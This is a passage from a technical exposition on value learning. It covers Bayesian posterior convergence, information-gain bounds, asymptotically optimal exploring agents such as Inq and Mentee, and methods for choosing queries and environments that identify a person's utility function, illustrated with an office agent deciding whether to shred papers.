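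One REVOIR experiment suggests a way to make early stopping safer. In a second version of the ambiguous-question task, the user could correct the assistant after it answered. With the small Llama-3.1-8B model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections). It asked less because it predicted that a provisional answer would often produce the same information as a question. The agent in the papers example can't do this because shredding is final. If it kept the papers in a box for a week before shredding them, the owner could object during that time, and the agent would get separating evidence without asking another question.

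## What unlimited evidence can and cannot settle

A value learner stops asking questions when asking another would lose it more than the answer would gain. Even if it kept acting and observing forever, it might not identify the intended utility function. It would almost certainly never rule that function out, and it would learn to predict its own observations very accurately, but both results hold even for an agent that never takes an action that would distinguish the candidate utility functions.

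### Why the agent never rules out the truth

Let U* be the intended utility function, w₀ its prior probability and wₜ its posterior probability after t observations. Bayes' rule, turned upside down, gives

1/wₜ = (1/w₀) × P(o₁ … oₜ | a₁ … aₜ) ÷ P(o₁ … oₜ | a₁ … aₜ, U*)

The numerator is the agent's own probability for the observations, averaged over all its candidates. For the next observation o, write P(o) for the agent's probability and P(o | U*) for the true one. The observation multiplies 1/wₜ by P(o) ÷ P(o | U*), so the expected new value is

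Σ_o P(o | U*) × (1/wₜ) × P(o) ÷ P(o | U*) = (1/wₜ) × Σ_o P(o) = 1/wₜ

So on average 1/w doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. (If some observation is impossible under U*, the sum leaves it out and 1/w falls on average, which only helps.)

In the papers example, suppose the owner does value the papers, so 1/w starts at 10. The answer "they can go" has probability 0.2 and raises 1/w to 37. The answer "I need those" has probability 0.8 and lowers it to 3.25. The average of 1/w after the answer is 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 3.25 = 10.

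Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that, with probability 1, the truth's posterior probability w stays above some positive number forever. The proof uses the fact that 1/w is a martingale. Since 1/w is never negative, it converges to a finite limit and can't grow without bound. Their hypotheses are environments rather than utility functions, but the proof needs only Bayes' rule and a positive prior.

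The same fact limits how far the posterior can fall. The chance that the posterior probability of U* ever falls to a fraction d of its prior is at most d. Call this chance p. If the process stops when w falls that far, the average of 1/w is still at most 1/w₀. Since 1/w is never negative and reaches 1/(d × w₀) with probability p, its average is also at least p ÷ (d × w₀). So p ÷ (d × w₀) is at most 1/w₀, which means p is at most d.

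The papers example comes close to this limit. When the agent shreds, the probability that the owner values the papers is 1/37, which is 0.27 times the prior of 0.1. An owner who values the papers should therefore lose them with probability at most 0.27, and the actual figure was 63/255, or about 0.25. The bound is slightly above the actual figure because it treats 1/w as zero when the agent tidies, but 1/w is then 73/64. Solving 37p + (73/64)(1 − p) = 10 gives the exact probability p that such an owner loses the papers.

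The bound holds however the agent chooses its actions, so the agent can't rule out U* by asking bad questions. But the guarantee is only relative to the prior. If U* starts with a probability of 0.001, there is at least an even chance that its probability stays above 0.0005 forever, which is too weak a guarantee to reassure the designers much.

The probabilities of the other candidates also converge. Under the agent's own beliefs, each candidate's posterior is a martingale between 0 and 1, so the agent is certain that it will converge. The agent is right, because it gives every event at least w₀ times its true probability, so any event it gives zero probability has a true probability of zero. But the beliefs may not converge to the truth. For example, the beliefs of the agent that tidies every evening converged on the first day, at odds of 9 to 1.

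### Why there is only so much to learn

The expected information gain of an action is how far the agent expects its posterior to move. After an observation changes the posterior from P(U | h) to P(U | h′), the information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Σ_U P(U | h′) × ln [ P(U | h′) ÷ P(U | h) ]

and the agent averages this over the observations it might make. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

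This average equals the amount by which the agent expects its entropy, −Σ_U P(U) × ln P(U), to fall. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it can't go below zero. The agent therefore can't expect to gain more information in its whole life than the entropy of its prior. In the papers example, the prior has an entropy of 0.325 nats and the first question has an expected gain of 0.073 nats, so the agent's expected lifetime gain is at most about 4.5 times the expected gain from the first question.

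These are the agent's expectations, which average over both kinds of owner. If the owner values the papers, the agent may be more surprised than it expects. Since the agent gives every event at least w₀ times its true probability, its expected gains add up to at most 0.325 ÷ 0.1 = 3.25 nats on average. So on average at most 325 steps can have an expected gain above 0.01. Infinitely many non-negative numbers with a finite total must shrink towards zero, so the expected gain per step goes to zero with probability 1.

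The entropy of a prior over infinitely many candidates can be infinite if the probabilities fall too slowly. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by giving each environment ν a probability proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν and ε is a small positive number.

### Accurate predictions about familiar actions

An agent with little left to gain from what it is doing must also predict the results well. Cohen and colleagues use an identity from earlier work to show this. For any course of action,

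expected information gain = Σ_U P(U | h) × D(U)

where D(U) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between candidate U's predictions and the agent's own averaged predictions. No term in the sum is negative, so wₜ × D(U*) is at most the total, and

D(U*) ≤ expected information gain ÷ wₜ

The expected gain goes to zero while wₜ stays above some positive number, so D(U*) also goes to zero. The agent's predictions about what it will see next approach the true probabilities.

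If the owner values the papers, the bound on D(U*) before the agent's first question about them is 0.073 ÷ 0.1 = 0.73. The actual divergence is 0.64, because the agent gives the answer "I need those" a probability of 0.26 when the true probability is 0.8. If the agent kept asking, its probability would converge to the true one.

However, the argument covers only the actions the agent keeps taking. The agent that tidies every evening expects to learn nothing from tidying again, but its predictions about the owner's answers never improve. Expected information gain can reach zero because an agent has identified the intended utility function or because it only takes actions that can't reveal it.

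### Two standards for learning in the long run

Theorists who study general reinforcement learning ask whether an agent eventually acts as well as one that knew its environment from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this. Let V*(hₜ) be the value of the best possible policy from history hₜ onwards, and V^π(hₜ) the value of the agent's policy, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

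V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0

in every environment in some large class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first n steps goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Both definitions compare policies from the agent's current position. An agent therefore counts as optimal even if it has trapped itself in a state where every policy earns nothing. Lattimore and Hutter think this is unavoidable for learners in environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

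Marcus Hutter conjectured that AIXI, the idealised Bayesian reward maximiser, was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau disproved this and extended the result to any fixed prior. His key idea, according to Lattimore and Hutter, was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

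*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how this happens. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 0 before step i and 1 from step i onwards, and the agent doesn't know i. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, starting from 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

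The probability that the risky action already yields a reward at the start is 1/4. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should explore. If it instead first tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never yields a reward is then 102/103. Another attempt, however much later, is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent plays safe from then on and learns nothing more. If the risky action starts yielding a reward at step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could have had from that point, even though its prior gave this possibility positive probability. The shopkeepers who never find the right price get stuck in much the same way.

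### What kind of agent could succeed

Lattimore and Hutter found that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments.

In one environment, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical, except that a long enough run of "down" after that time makes "down" give a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same thing in both environments. In the second, it gets a value of at most 1/2 when it could get at least 3/4.

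They also proved that no computable agent is even weakly optimal. If a computer can run the agent's policy, it can also run an environment that predicts each of the agent's actions and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action.

The problem is harder if the agent looks further ahead as it ages. This happens, for example, if it weights the reward at step k by 1/(k(k + 1)), because at age t half of its remaining weight lies beyond age 2t. Unlocking a reward might then require an unbroken run of exploration from t to 2t. An agent that kept trying such runs would spend a fixed share of its life on them, and one that gave up might miss the reward. Under this discounting, no agent of this kind is weakly optimal.

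With ordinary discounting by γ^t, a weakly optimal agent exists, though nobody could compute it exactly. It lists the possible environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At step t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so there are infinitely many bursts, and eventually each one is longer than the stretch of future the agent cares about. Each burst that long has some fixed chance of following the best plan by accident, so the agent eventually discovers any mistake that would keep reducing its reward. The bursts also become rare enough that they barely affect its average performance.

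### Inq

Randomising also makes strong optimality possible. An agent can let its chance of exploring at each step go to zero and still explore infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is a plan for the next m actions, which may depend on what Inq sees along the way, and for each m Inq finds the one with the highest expected information gain. It takes that plan's first action with probability

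min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant set by the designers. It applies the same rule to continuing expeditions that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. The limits 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to exactly 1 over all lengths and starting times, so the total chance of exploring never exceeds 1.

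An expedition of ten steps happens only if Inq randomly decides to continue it ten times in a row. This looks inefficient, but committing to long expeditions would repeatedly cause its value to drop sharply.

Suppose an agent with Inq's rule can either tidy the papers or ask the owner about them each evening. With η = 1, one-step expeditions alone give it a 7% chance of asking on the first evening. If it asks and hears "they can go", the odds rise to 36 to 1, the expected gain from another question falls to 0.022 nats, and the chance of asking falls to about 2%.

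The theorem is that Inq's value approaches the best possible value with probability 1. It assumes that

- the true environment belongs to the class Inq considers, which can include every computable environment, random ones included;
- every environment in the class has positive prior probability, and the prior has finite entropy;
- rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has a bounded horizon, meaning that it doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages.

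The proof combines the earlier results. If the best expedition of some length kept offering substantial information, Inq would complete such expeditions infinitely often and gain infinite information, which is impossible. So even the most informative expedition eventually offers almost nothing, and all other courses of action offer less. Because Inq always assigns the truth at least some minimum probability, its predictions become accurate for any plan of a fixed length, including plans it isn't following. It can then pick the best plan, and by that time it explores so rarely that exploring hardly lowers its reward.

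Inq isn't computable over all computable environments, although it would be over a finite class. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails without the bounded horizon. They also point out that an agent satisfies the definition if it destroys itself on the first step and then receives nothing whatever it does.

Experiments compared an approximate version of Inq with two weakly optimal agents, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, on grids with a single dispenser that dispensed reward 75% of the time. Thompson sampling repeatedly draws an environment at random from the posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one. BayesExp explores whenever the expected gain exceeds a shrinking threshold. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid. Exploring such a grid well only requires visiting new squares, so the experiment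 provides little evidence about learning what people want.

### From rewards to utilities

In all of these results, the agent observes its reward. Two environments that assign the same probability to every observation therefore also give the same rewards, and an agent that can predict the results of every plan can also predict each plan's reward. A value learner may never observe its utility, so it may make accurate predictions without learning which outcomes are good.

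If a value learner used Inq's exploration rule, each hypothesis would combine a candidate utility function with a description of how the world and its people respond. The argument about predictions would still apply, because it depends only on how probabilities change with observations.

If some available action keeps distinguishing two candidates, the agent will learn which one is true. Suppose the owner is willing to answer a question about the papers on any evening. The expected gain from asking depends only on the current odds, and it approaches zero only as the agent approaches certainty. Since the gain must go to zero but the truth's probability can't, that probability must go to 1. The agent can't stop asking permanently, because its odds would then stay fixed, as would its chance of asking each evening, and it would eventually ask again.

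The agent has to keep getting opportunities to ask, though. If the owner retires after a month in which the agent asked twice, the agent keeps whatever odds it has reached. This doesn't contradict the theorem about predictions, because the agent's predictions about the future are still accurate when there are no more answers to predict.

If candidate utility functions predict the same observations whatever the agent does, no evidence can change their odds relative to one another. In the scanner example, every expedition has zero expected information gain about whether the owner needs the originals, so Inq's rule never prompts the agent to explore this. The optimality result then implies only that the agent could eventually do nearly as well as possible by the average of the utilities it can't tell apart, weighted by their prior odds. The agent that tidied and the agent that shredded in that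 example differed only in their priors, and both could meet this standard.

### When the posterior concentrates

Inq's theorem doesn't describe how many questions an agent needs. For that, it helps to follow the log odds of the intended utility function U* against another candidate U. An observation o adds

ln [ P(o | U*) ÷ P(o | U) ]

to them. If U* is correct, the average of this quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two candidates' predictions, which is positive whenever the predictions differ.

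For a finite set of candidates, the posterior concentrates on the intended utility function if three conditions hold. First, the intended function has positive prior probability. Second, for each rival, the agent asks infinitely many questions that separate that rival from the intended function. Third, the answers to these questions favour the intended function by at least some fixed margin on average, and no single answer can move the log odds by more than a fixed amount. By the law of large numbers, the average shift per separating question then stays positive, so the log odds in favour of the intended function grow without bound.

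The fixed margin matters because without it, even unlimited questions can provide only limited information. Suppose the owner gets bored, so that the t-th answer is right with probability 0.5 + 0.3/t. Every answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, but all of them together shift the log odds toward the truth by only about 1.3 nats on average. An agent that starts at 9 to 1 against the truth would typically still be at more than 2 to 1 against it after infinitely many questions.

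However, the agent can learn even when most of the answers are wrong. If it knows that the owner says the opposite of what they mean 80% of the time, it learns exactly as much as it would from an owner who is right 80% of the time.

Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) prove a theorem of this form in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, but for causal graphs rather than utilities. A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly influence which others. Their system asks an expert about two variables at a time, and the expert says which way the arrow between them points or that there isn't one. If the correct answer is always the expert's most likely one, and the system asks about every ambiguous pair infinitely often, then its posterior concentrates on the true graph up to Markov equivalence. This means that the system may not resolve which graph is true among those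 that can't be distinguished using the original data.

They describe the theorem as a guarantee under idealised conditions rather than an account of what happens with a limited number of questions. For that, they add a bound. Suppose the agent has asked N separating questions, each answer shifts the log odds towards the truth by Δ on average, and no answer shifts them by more than L. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the odds against the truth are at most

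(initial odds against it) × exp( −N × [ Δ − L × √(2 ln(1/α) ÷ N) ] )

In the papers example, each answer moves the log odds by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, towards the truth with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The average shift towards the truth is therefore 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats. If the owner values the papers, the agent starts at 9 to 1 against the truth. Reaching 99 to 1 in favour of it takes a shift of ln 9 + ln 99 = 6.8 nats, or about eight questions at the average rate.

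Eight questions are often too few, because the answers vary. After eight, the odds favor the truth by at least 99 to 1 only about half the time. After 17, they do so 96% of the time. The more conservative bound from Bonilla and colleagues requires 31 questions to guarantee a probability of 95%.

The agent that follows the best plan asks far fewer questions. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2 and the owner values the papers, it asks 3.4 questions on average and then acts. It therefore fails the condition of asking infinitely often, unless its designers force it to explore. Bonilla and colleagues suggest this for their own system, where occasional random questions could ensure that every ambiguous pair is examined.

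### The danger of trying everything

Asking the owner another question is harmless, but other kinds of exploration can cause harm. Cohen and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

A strongly optimal agent provably has to carry out every computable plan, for any number of consecutive steps, infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it tried a plan in one of these situations only a thousand times, some computable environment would behave exactly like the real one up to that point but give the maximum reward forever after the thousand-and-first attempt. The agent would never find this out, so it wouldn't be optimal in that environment.

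Suppose a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it in a certain recurring situation. The agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99^500, which is less than 1%. Because it makes infinitely many attempts, it is destroyed with probability 1 unless it at some point loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, in which the opportunity for self-destruction may still arise, but in a share of the agent's time that approaches zero.

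The proof works for any event, not only the agent's own destruction. For example, it shows that the agent will either eventually shred the owner's only copy of a deed or permanently lose any real chance to do so.

One assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, is that the true environment never lets the agent stay close to the maximum reward forever. Otherwise the agent could be optimal without exploring further, though they note that all the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. The dangerous opportunity must also keep recurring, with a chance of disaster that doesn't shrink to zero.

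The most demanding requirement is that the agent be optimal in every computable environment, including ones where the thousand-and-first disaster leads to paradise. An agent that considers only a few candidate utility functions, and already knows what shredding does, has no such possibility to test. It can separate the candidates in the papers example by asking questions alone. "Incapacitated" is also a strong word for some of the ways an event can become impossible. If the owner locks the deeds in a safe, for example, the agent loses very little. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world is different, because so many ordinary abilities could be used for self-destruction.

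*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* makes it look sensible for AIXI to stop exploring. In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked why designers shouldn't then aim for a Bayes-optimal agent. One of the paper's authors replied that little can be said in general about how much such an agent will explore or learn, since this depends on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. For example, suppose a Bayes-optimal agent earns 0.5 per step and gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that any change in its behaviour would reduce its reward to zero forever. Since rewards never exceed 1, its expected reward after a change is at most 0.4 per step, which is less than it already earns. The agent therefore never changes its behaviour and never gets evidence about the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false and the agent gave the truth a prior probability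 of 0.4.

The same author advised against exploring ("Don't do it") and recommended leaving it to a person or another trusted entity. The paper's agent, Mentee, works this way. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on the expected information gain, and otherwise maximises expected reward. If Mentee has a bounded horizon, and its priors include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

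A value learner that explored only through a mentor would get evidence that distinguishes between candidate utility functions only from actions the mentor is willing to take. For example, a mentor who acted as a careful office assistant would ask the owner about the papers, so the agent's doubt about them could disappear. If two candidates differ only in their predictions about actions the mentor avoids, the agent's odds between them would not change.

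## Choosing queries and environments that separate the candidates

Besides observing a person's ordinary work, designers can put the person in a situation where the candidate utility functions recommend different behaviour, or have the agent ask a question whose answer distinguishes the candidates. The agent can choose these queries as it goes, or the designers can fix the queries, or a rule for choosing them, before it starts.

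### Questions fixed in advance

In the papers example, the agent decided when to stop asking, and an owner who needed the papers lost them about 25% of the time. Suppose the designers instead make the agent ask exactly three questions before it acts, and it shreds the papers if at least two answers are "they can go". An owner who needs the papers gives two or more wrong answers with probability 0.104, so the risk falls to about 10%. An agent that starts at 36 to 1, and would otherwise ask nothing, now shreds papers the owner needs about half the time instead of every time.

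Starting from odds of 9 to 1, the agent expects a utility of 1.90 under the fixed schedule, compared with 2.15 under its own best plan. The first two answers agree about two times in three, and the third question then can't change what the agent does. However, the fixed schedule prevents the agent from skipping a question because it dislikes the likely answer.

Designers can avoid much of this waste by fixing a rule for choosing queries rather than a list of queries. Under such a rule, the next query can depend on earlier answers without depending on what the agent would gain from it. Most of the methods below work this way.

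### Free choice of the dynamics

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will and then observe what a person does in every state, assuming the person always acts optimally. Their two-stage algorithm uses only two actions and recovers the person's rewards to any desired accuracy, except for scale and an added constant, which no behaviour reveals.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter divides the states into pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the person where she is and the other moves her to the paired state. If she stays in s rather than moving to s′, then R(s) is at least R(s′). One experiment compares all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Finding the best of d states takes about log₂ d experiments, and finding the worst takes the same number.

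The second stage compares every other state with the best and worst states. The experimenter makes those two states permanent, so a person who enters either one stays there. In any other state s, the person can stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. Taking it shows that R(s) is at most 1 − α, and refusing it shows that R(s) is at least 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α after each choice, halving the range of possible values for R(s).

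For example, suppose the rewards of rooms A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0. In room B, the person refuses gambles worth 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and then takes one worth 0.9375. These four experiments place R(B) between 0.875 and 0.9375.

The experimenter can search for all the states' rewards at the same time, so adding states does not lengthen the second stage. With 1,000 states and a permitted error of 0.01, the algorithm needs at most 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 6 for the gambles. The number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

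Amin and Singh say that expecting this much control over a person's environment is unrealistic. But the algorithm shows that the ambiguity left by a single environment comes from the choice of environment, rather than from a limit on what behaviour can reveal.

### Standard gambles

The second stage uses the standard gamble, an old method from decision theory in which a person chooses between a sure outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one. The probability of the better outcome at which she is indifferent shows how much she values the sure outcome relative to the other two.

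Amin and Singh assume that the person maximises her expected total reward. If she were averse to risk, the same gambles would measure how much she values the total reward from staying in s forever, which need not be proportional to R(s). Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study people who maximise the expected value of U(total reward), where the observer knows the reward but not U. They asked 15 people what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten made choices that depended on how much they had already won, which existing models in inverse reinforcement learning do not allow for.

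A single environment usually leaves U undetermined. Suppose a person prefers equal chances of winning 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 to equal chances of winning 0.25 or 0.75. If we set U(0) to 0, this preference shows only that U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). Two functions that meet this condition can differ on a new lottery, such as a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of nothing.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a free choice of environments and rewards removes the ambiguity. Each environment lasts H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The utility function U is continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. U cannot be measured by comparing each total with a lottery between 0 and H, because no environment can produce that lottery. Both outcomes begin with the same action in the same state, so they share the first reward, which would have to be 1 for a total of H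 and 0 for a total of 0.

They get around this with three smaller gambles. In each one, the experimenter finds the probability q of the larger prize at which the person is indifferent between the lottery and the sure total:

U(1.5) = q₁ × H + (1 − q₁) × U(1)

U(1) = q₂ × U(1.5) + (1 − q₂) × U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃ × U(1)

These are three equations in three unknowns. If H is 2 and the person is indifferent at 1/2, 4/7 and 5/7, the solution is U(0.5) = 1, U(1) = 1.4 and U(1.5) = 1.7. She is risk-averse, because a risk-neutral person would have U(1) = 1. Now that U(1) is known, one more gamble determines the utility of any other total. The experimenter compares totals below 1 with a lottery between 0 and 1, and totals above 1 with a lottery between 1 and H.

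The proof assumes that the experimenter sees all the optimal policies in every possible environment, and so can tell exactly when the person is indifferent. For limited data, Lazzati and Metelli offer algorithms that find a utility function under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, but there may be many such functions.

### A fixed menu of environments

Usually the experimenter can choose only from certain environments. In Amin and Singh's second setting, these might be all the mazes one can build by placing walls on a grid. Each experiment rules out the rewards under which the observed behaviour would not be optimal. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards if the person's behaviour were as uninformative as possible. The experimenter can measure volume with any probability distribution. If that distribution is a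 value learner's prior, the volume ruled out is the prior probability of those rewards.

An experiment with a given result excludes a fixed set of rewards, so it removes less volume if earlier experiments have already excluded some of them. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity. It rules out a case that can make greedy choices poor in other problems, where two environments are useless separately but decisive together.

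It leads to a guarantee in a few steps. Suppose the best plan with n experiments is sure to rule out a volume OPT, and the greedy algorithm has ruled out f so far. Running the whole of that plan now would bring the total to at least OPT, so its n experiments would together add at least OPT − f. By submodularity, their separate gains, if each came next, add up to at least as much. At least one of them would therefore gain (OPT − f)/n or more, and the greedy choice is at least as good. Each greedy step closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap, so after B experiments

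remaining gap ≤ OPT × (1 − 1/n)^B ≤ OPT × e^(−B/n)

If the best plan takes 10 experiments, the greedy algorithm comes within 1% of that plan's result after at most 10 × ln 100, or about 46, experiments. The full proof also has to account for the experimenter not knowing how the person will behave in untried environments.

Amin and Singh tested the algorithm on simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The error was the largest mistake about any square's reward, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the lowest error was above 5. After 25 mazes, greedy selection had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. Greedy selection matched that method's final error after 16 mazes, although it chose from only 10 randomly generated mazes at each step.

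### Why two environments can be enough

Amin and Singh's person never makes a mistake, but an observer can learn more from someone who sometimes does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a person who maximises her reward plus λ times the entropy of her action probabilities. This "entropy-regularised" behaviour is the same as choosing with Boltzmann noise, where β = 1/λ. If an observer knows her policy π exactly, the rewards that explain it are

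R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

where v(s) is the value to her of being in state s. Every choice of the numbers v(s) gives a reward that fits, so one number per state remains free. A count of unknowns gives the same result. With d states and k actions there are dk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only d(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

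A second environment gives another expression for the same rewards, with its own values in place of v. Setting the two expressions equal gives dk linear equations in 2d unknown values. If the environments differ enough, only an added constant remains undetermined.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a checkable condition for when two environments are "different enough". The condition uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a, made by placing I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side, where the superscripts number the environments. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2d − 1 (that is, 2d − 1 linearly independent columns).

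In the earlier example, a person chose between a safe action worth 1.5 and a risky one that led to state X or Y with equal probability. Her choices revealed only the average of the rewards in X and Y, so they couldn't separate R₁ (1 and 1) from R₂ (3 and −1). If she faces the same choice with a 0.9 probability of X, her choices also reveal 0.9 times the reward in X plus 0.1 times the reward in Y. The average and this weighted sum together determine both rewards. With β = 1, she now takes the risky action 38% of the time under R₁ and 75% of the time under R₂.

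If the second environment raised the probability of X only to 0.51, she would take the risky action 37.8% of the time under R₁ and 38.7% under R₂. Unlimited data would still distinguish R₁ from R₂, but an observer would need roughly 1,500 times as many choices to get the same amount of evidence. Rolland and colleagues also warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the dynamics, so a check that uses estimated dynamics can give the wrong answer.

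Some rewards remain undetermined however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of both the person's actions and the rest of the state. A person may enjoy sunny days, but nothing they do brings more of them, so their behaviour doesn't reveal this preference. This is harmless if the agent can't affect the weather either. But a similar gap would matter if, for example, the person had never been able to adjust the office temperature and the agent could.

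### Choosing the next demonstration

Designers can use these results to check whether two environments would be enough, but not to choose the next environment when demonstrations are scarce. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a method for choosing in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, a learner picks one set of dynamics from a finite menu and observes one or more expert demonstrations. It then estimates the reward. They want a reward that can be used for planning in any environment on the menu, so they measure the loss in the environment where the learned reward does worst.

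This approach relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, so the learner only has to find the weights θ. The second is that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known temperature, which means the learner knows how noisy the expert's choices are.

For any given dynamics, some changes to θ leave the expert's behaviour the same, for example because they affect only states the expert can't reach. The remaining directions form what Villin and colleagues call the identifiable subspace. Some of these directions are easier to learn than others. If a small change to θ in one direction would alter the expert's behaviour a lot, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate θ in that direction.

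The learner needs a rough estimate of θ to calculate how informative an environment would be, so it begins with a warm-up phase in which it takes the environments in turn. After that, it picks the environment with the largest information gain. This gain is large when the environment is informative about a direction in which earlier demonstrations revealed little. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss from using the learned reward in any available environment is at most that environment's information gain times a common bound on the estimation error. The learner therefore picks the environment where this limit on the loss is highest.

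After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss on the menu is, with high probability, at most about

d* × d_U ÷ (n × m)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the menu can reveal, and d* measures how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they carry. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. This holds if the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and m is not too large.

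The number of environments on the menu affects only the length of the warm-up. This is an advantage over taking the environments in turn throughout, which uses 99% of the demonstrations on uninformative environments if only one in a hundred provides new information.

For an environment outside the menu, the bound has a second term, a bias that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. Its size depends on how heavily good planning in that environment relies on directions that no environment on the menu reveals. Only a better menu, which the designers must choose, can reduce this bias.

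In tests with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes by information gain without a warm-up phase reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, although the guarantee relies on the warm-up. The full method, which spent a third of its budget on the warm-up, caught up with the version without one only after about 60 demonstrations.

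Villin and colleagues also tested the rewards learned after 100 demonstrations on 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of menu: one in which all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and one in which some were nearly redundant and others were unusual.

| How the learner chose environments | Evenly varied menu | Unevenly varied menu |
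|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |

With the evenly varied menu, almost all of the improvement came from using several environments. The selection rule made little difference there, but it mattered more when the menu was uneven.

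The learner often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward. Someone choosing mazes by hand might well have rejected such mazes as useless.

All of these experts were simulated, with the same kind of noise the learner assumed. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the guarantees have an extra error term that depends on how far the expert is from optimal under the learner's assumptions. The paper also describes a version that selects every environment in advance by setting θ = 0 instead of estimating it.

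### Three rules for picking a question

A learner can judge a question by how much the answer would reveal about the utility function, by how much it would reveal about which action is best, or by how much it would improve the agent's decision. The learner may choose a different question under each rule.

Suppose the agent in the office may ask one question before it acts, and this time the owner always answers correctly. The agent is unsure about three unrelated things. The owner wants one of four plants on the windowsill, each equally likely, but the agent can't buy plants. The pens belong in the left or the right drawer with equal probability, and putting them in the wrong one reduces utility by 0.1. There is a 0.1 probability that the owner values the papers, and the utilities for shredding and tidying are the same as before.

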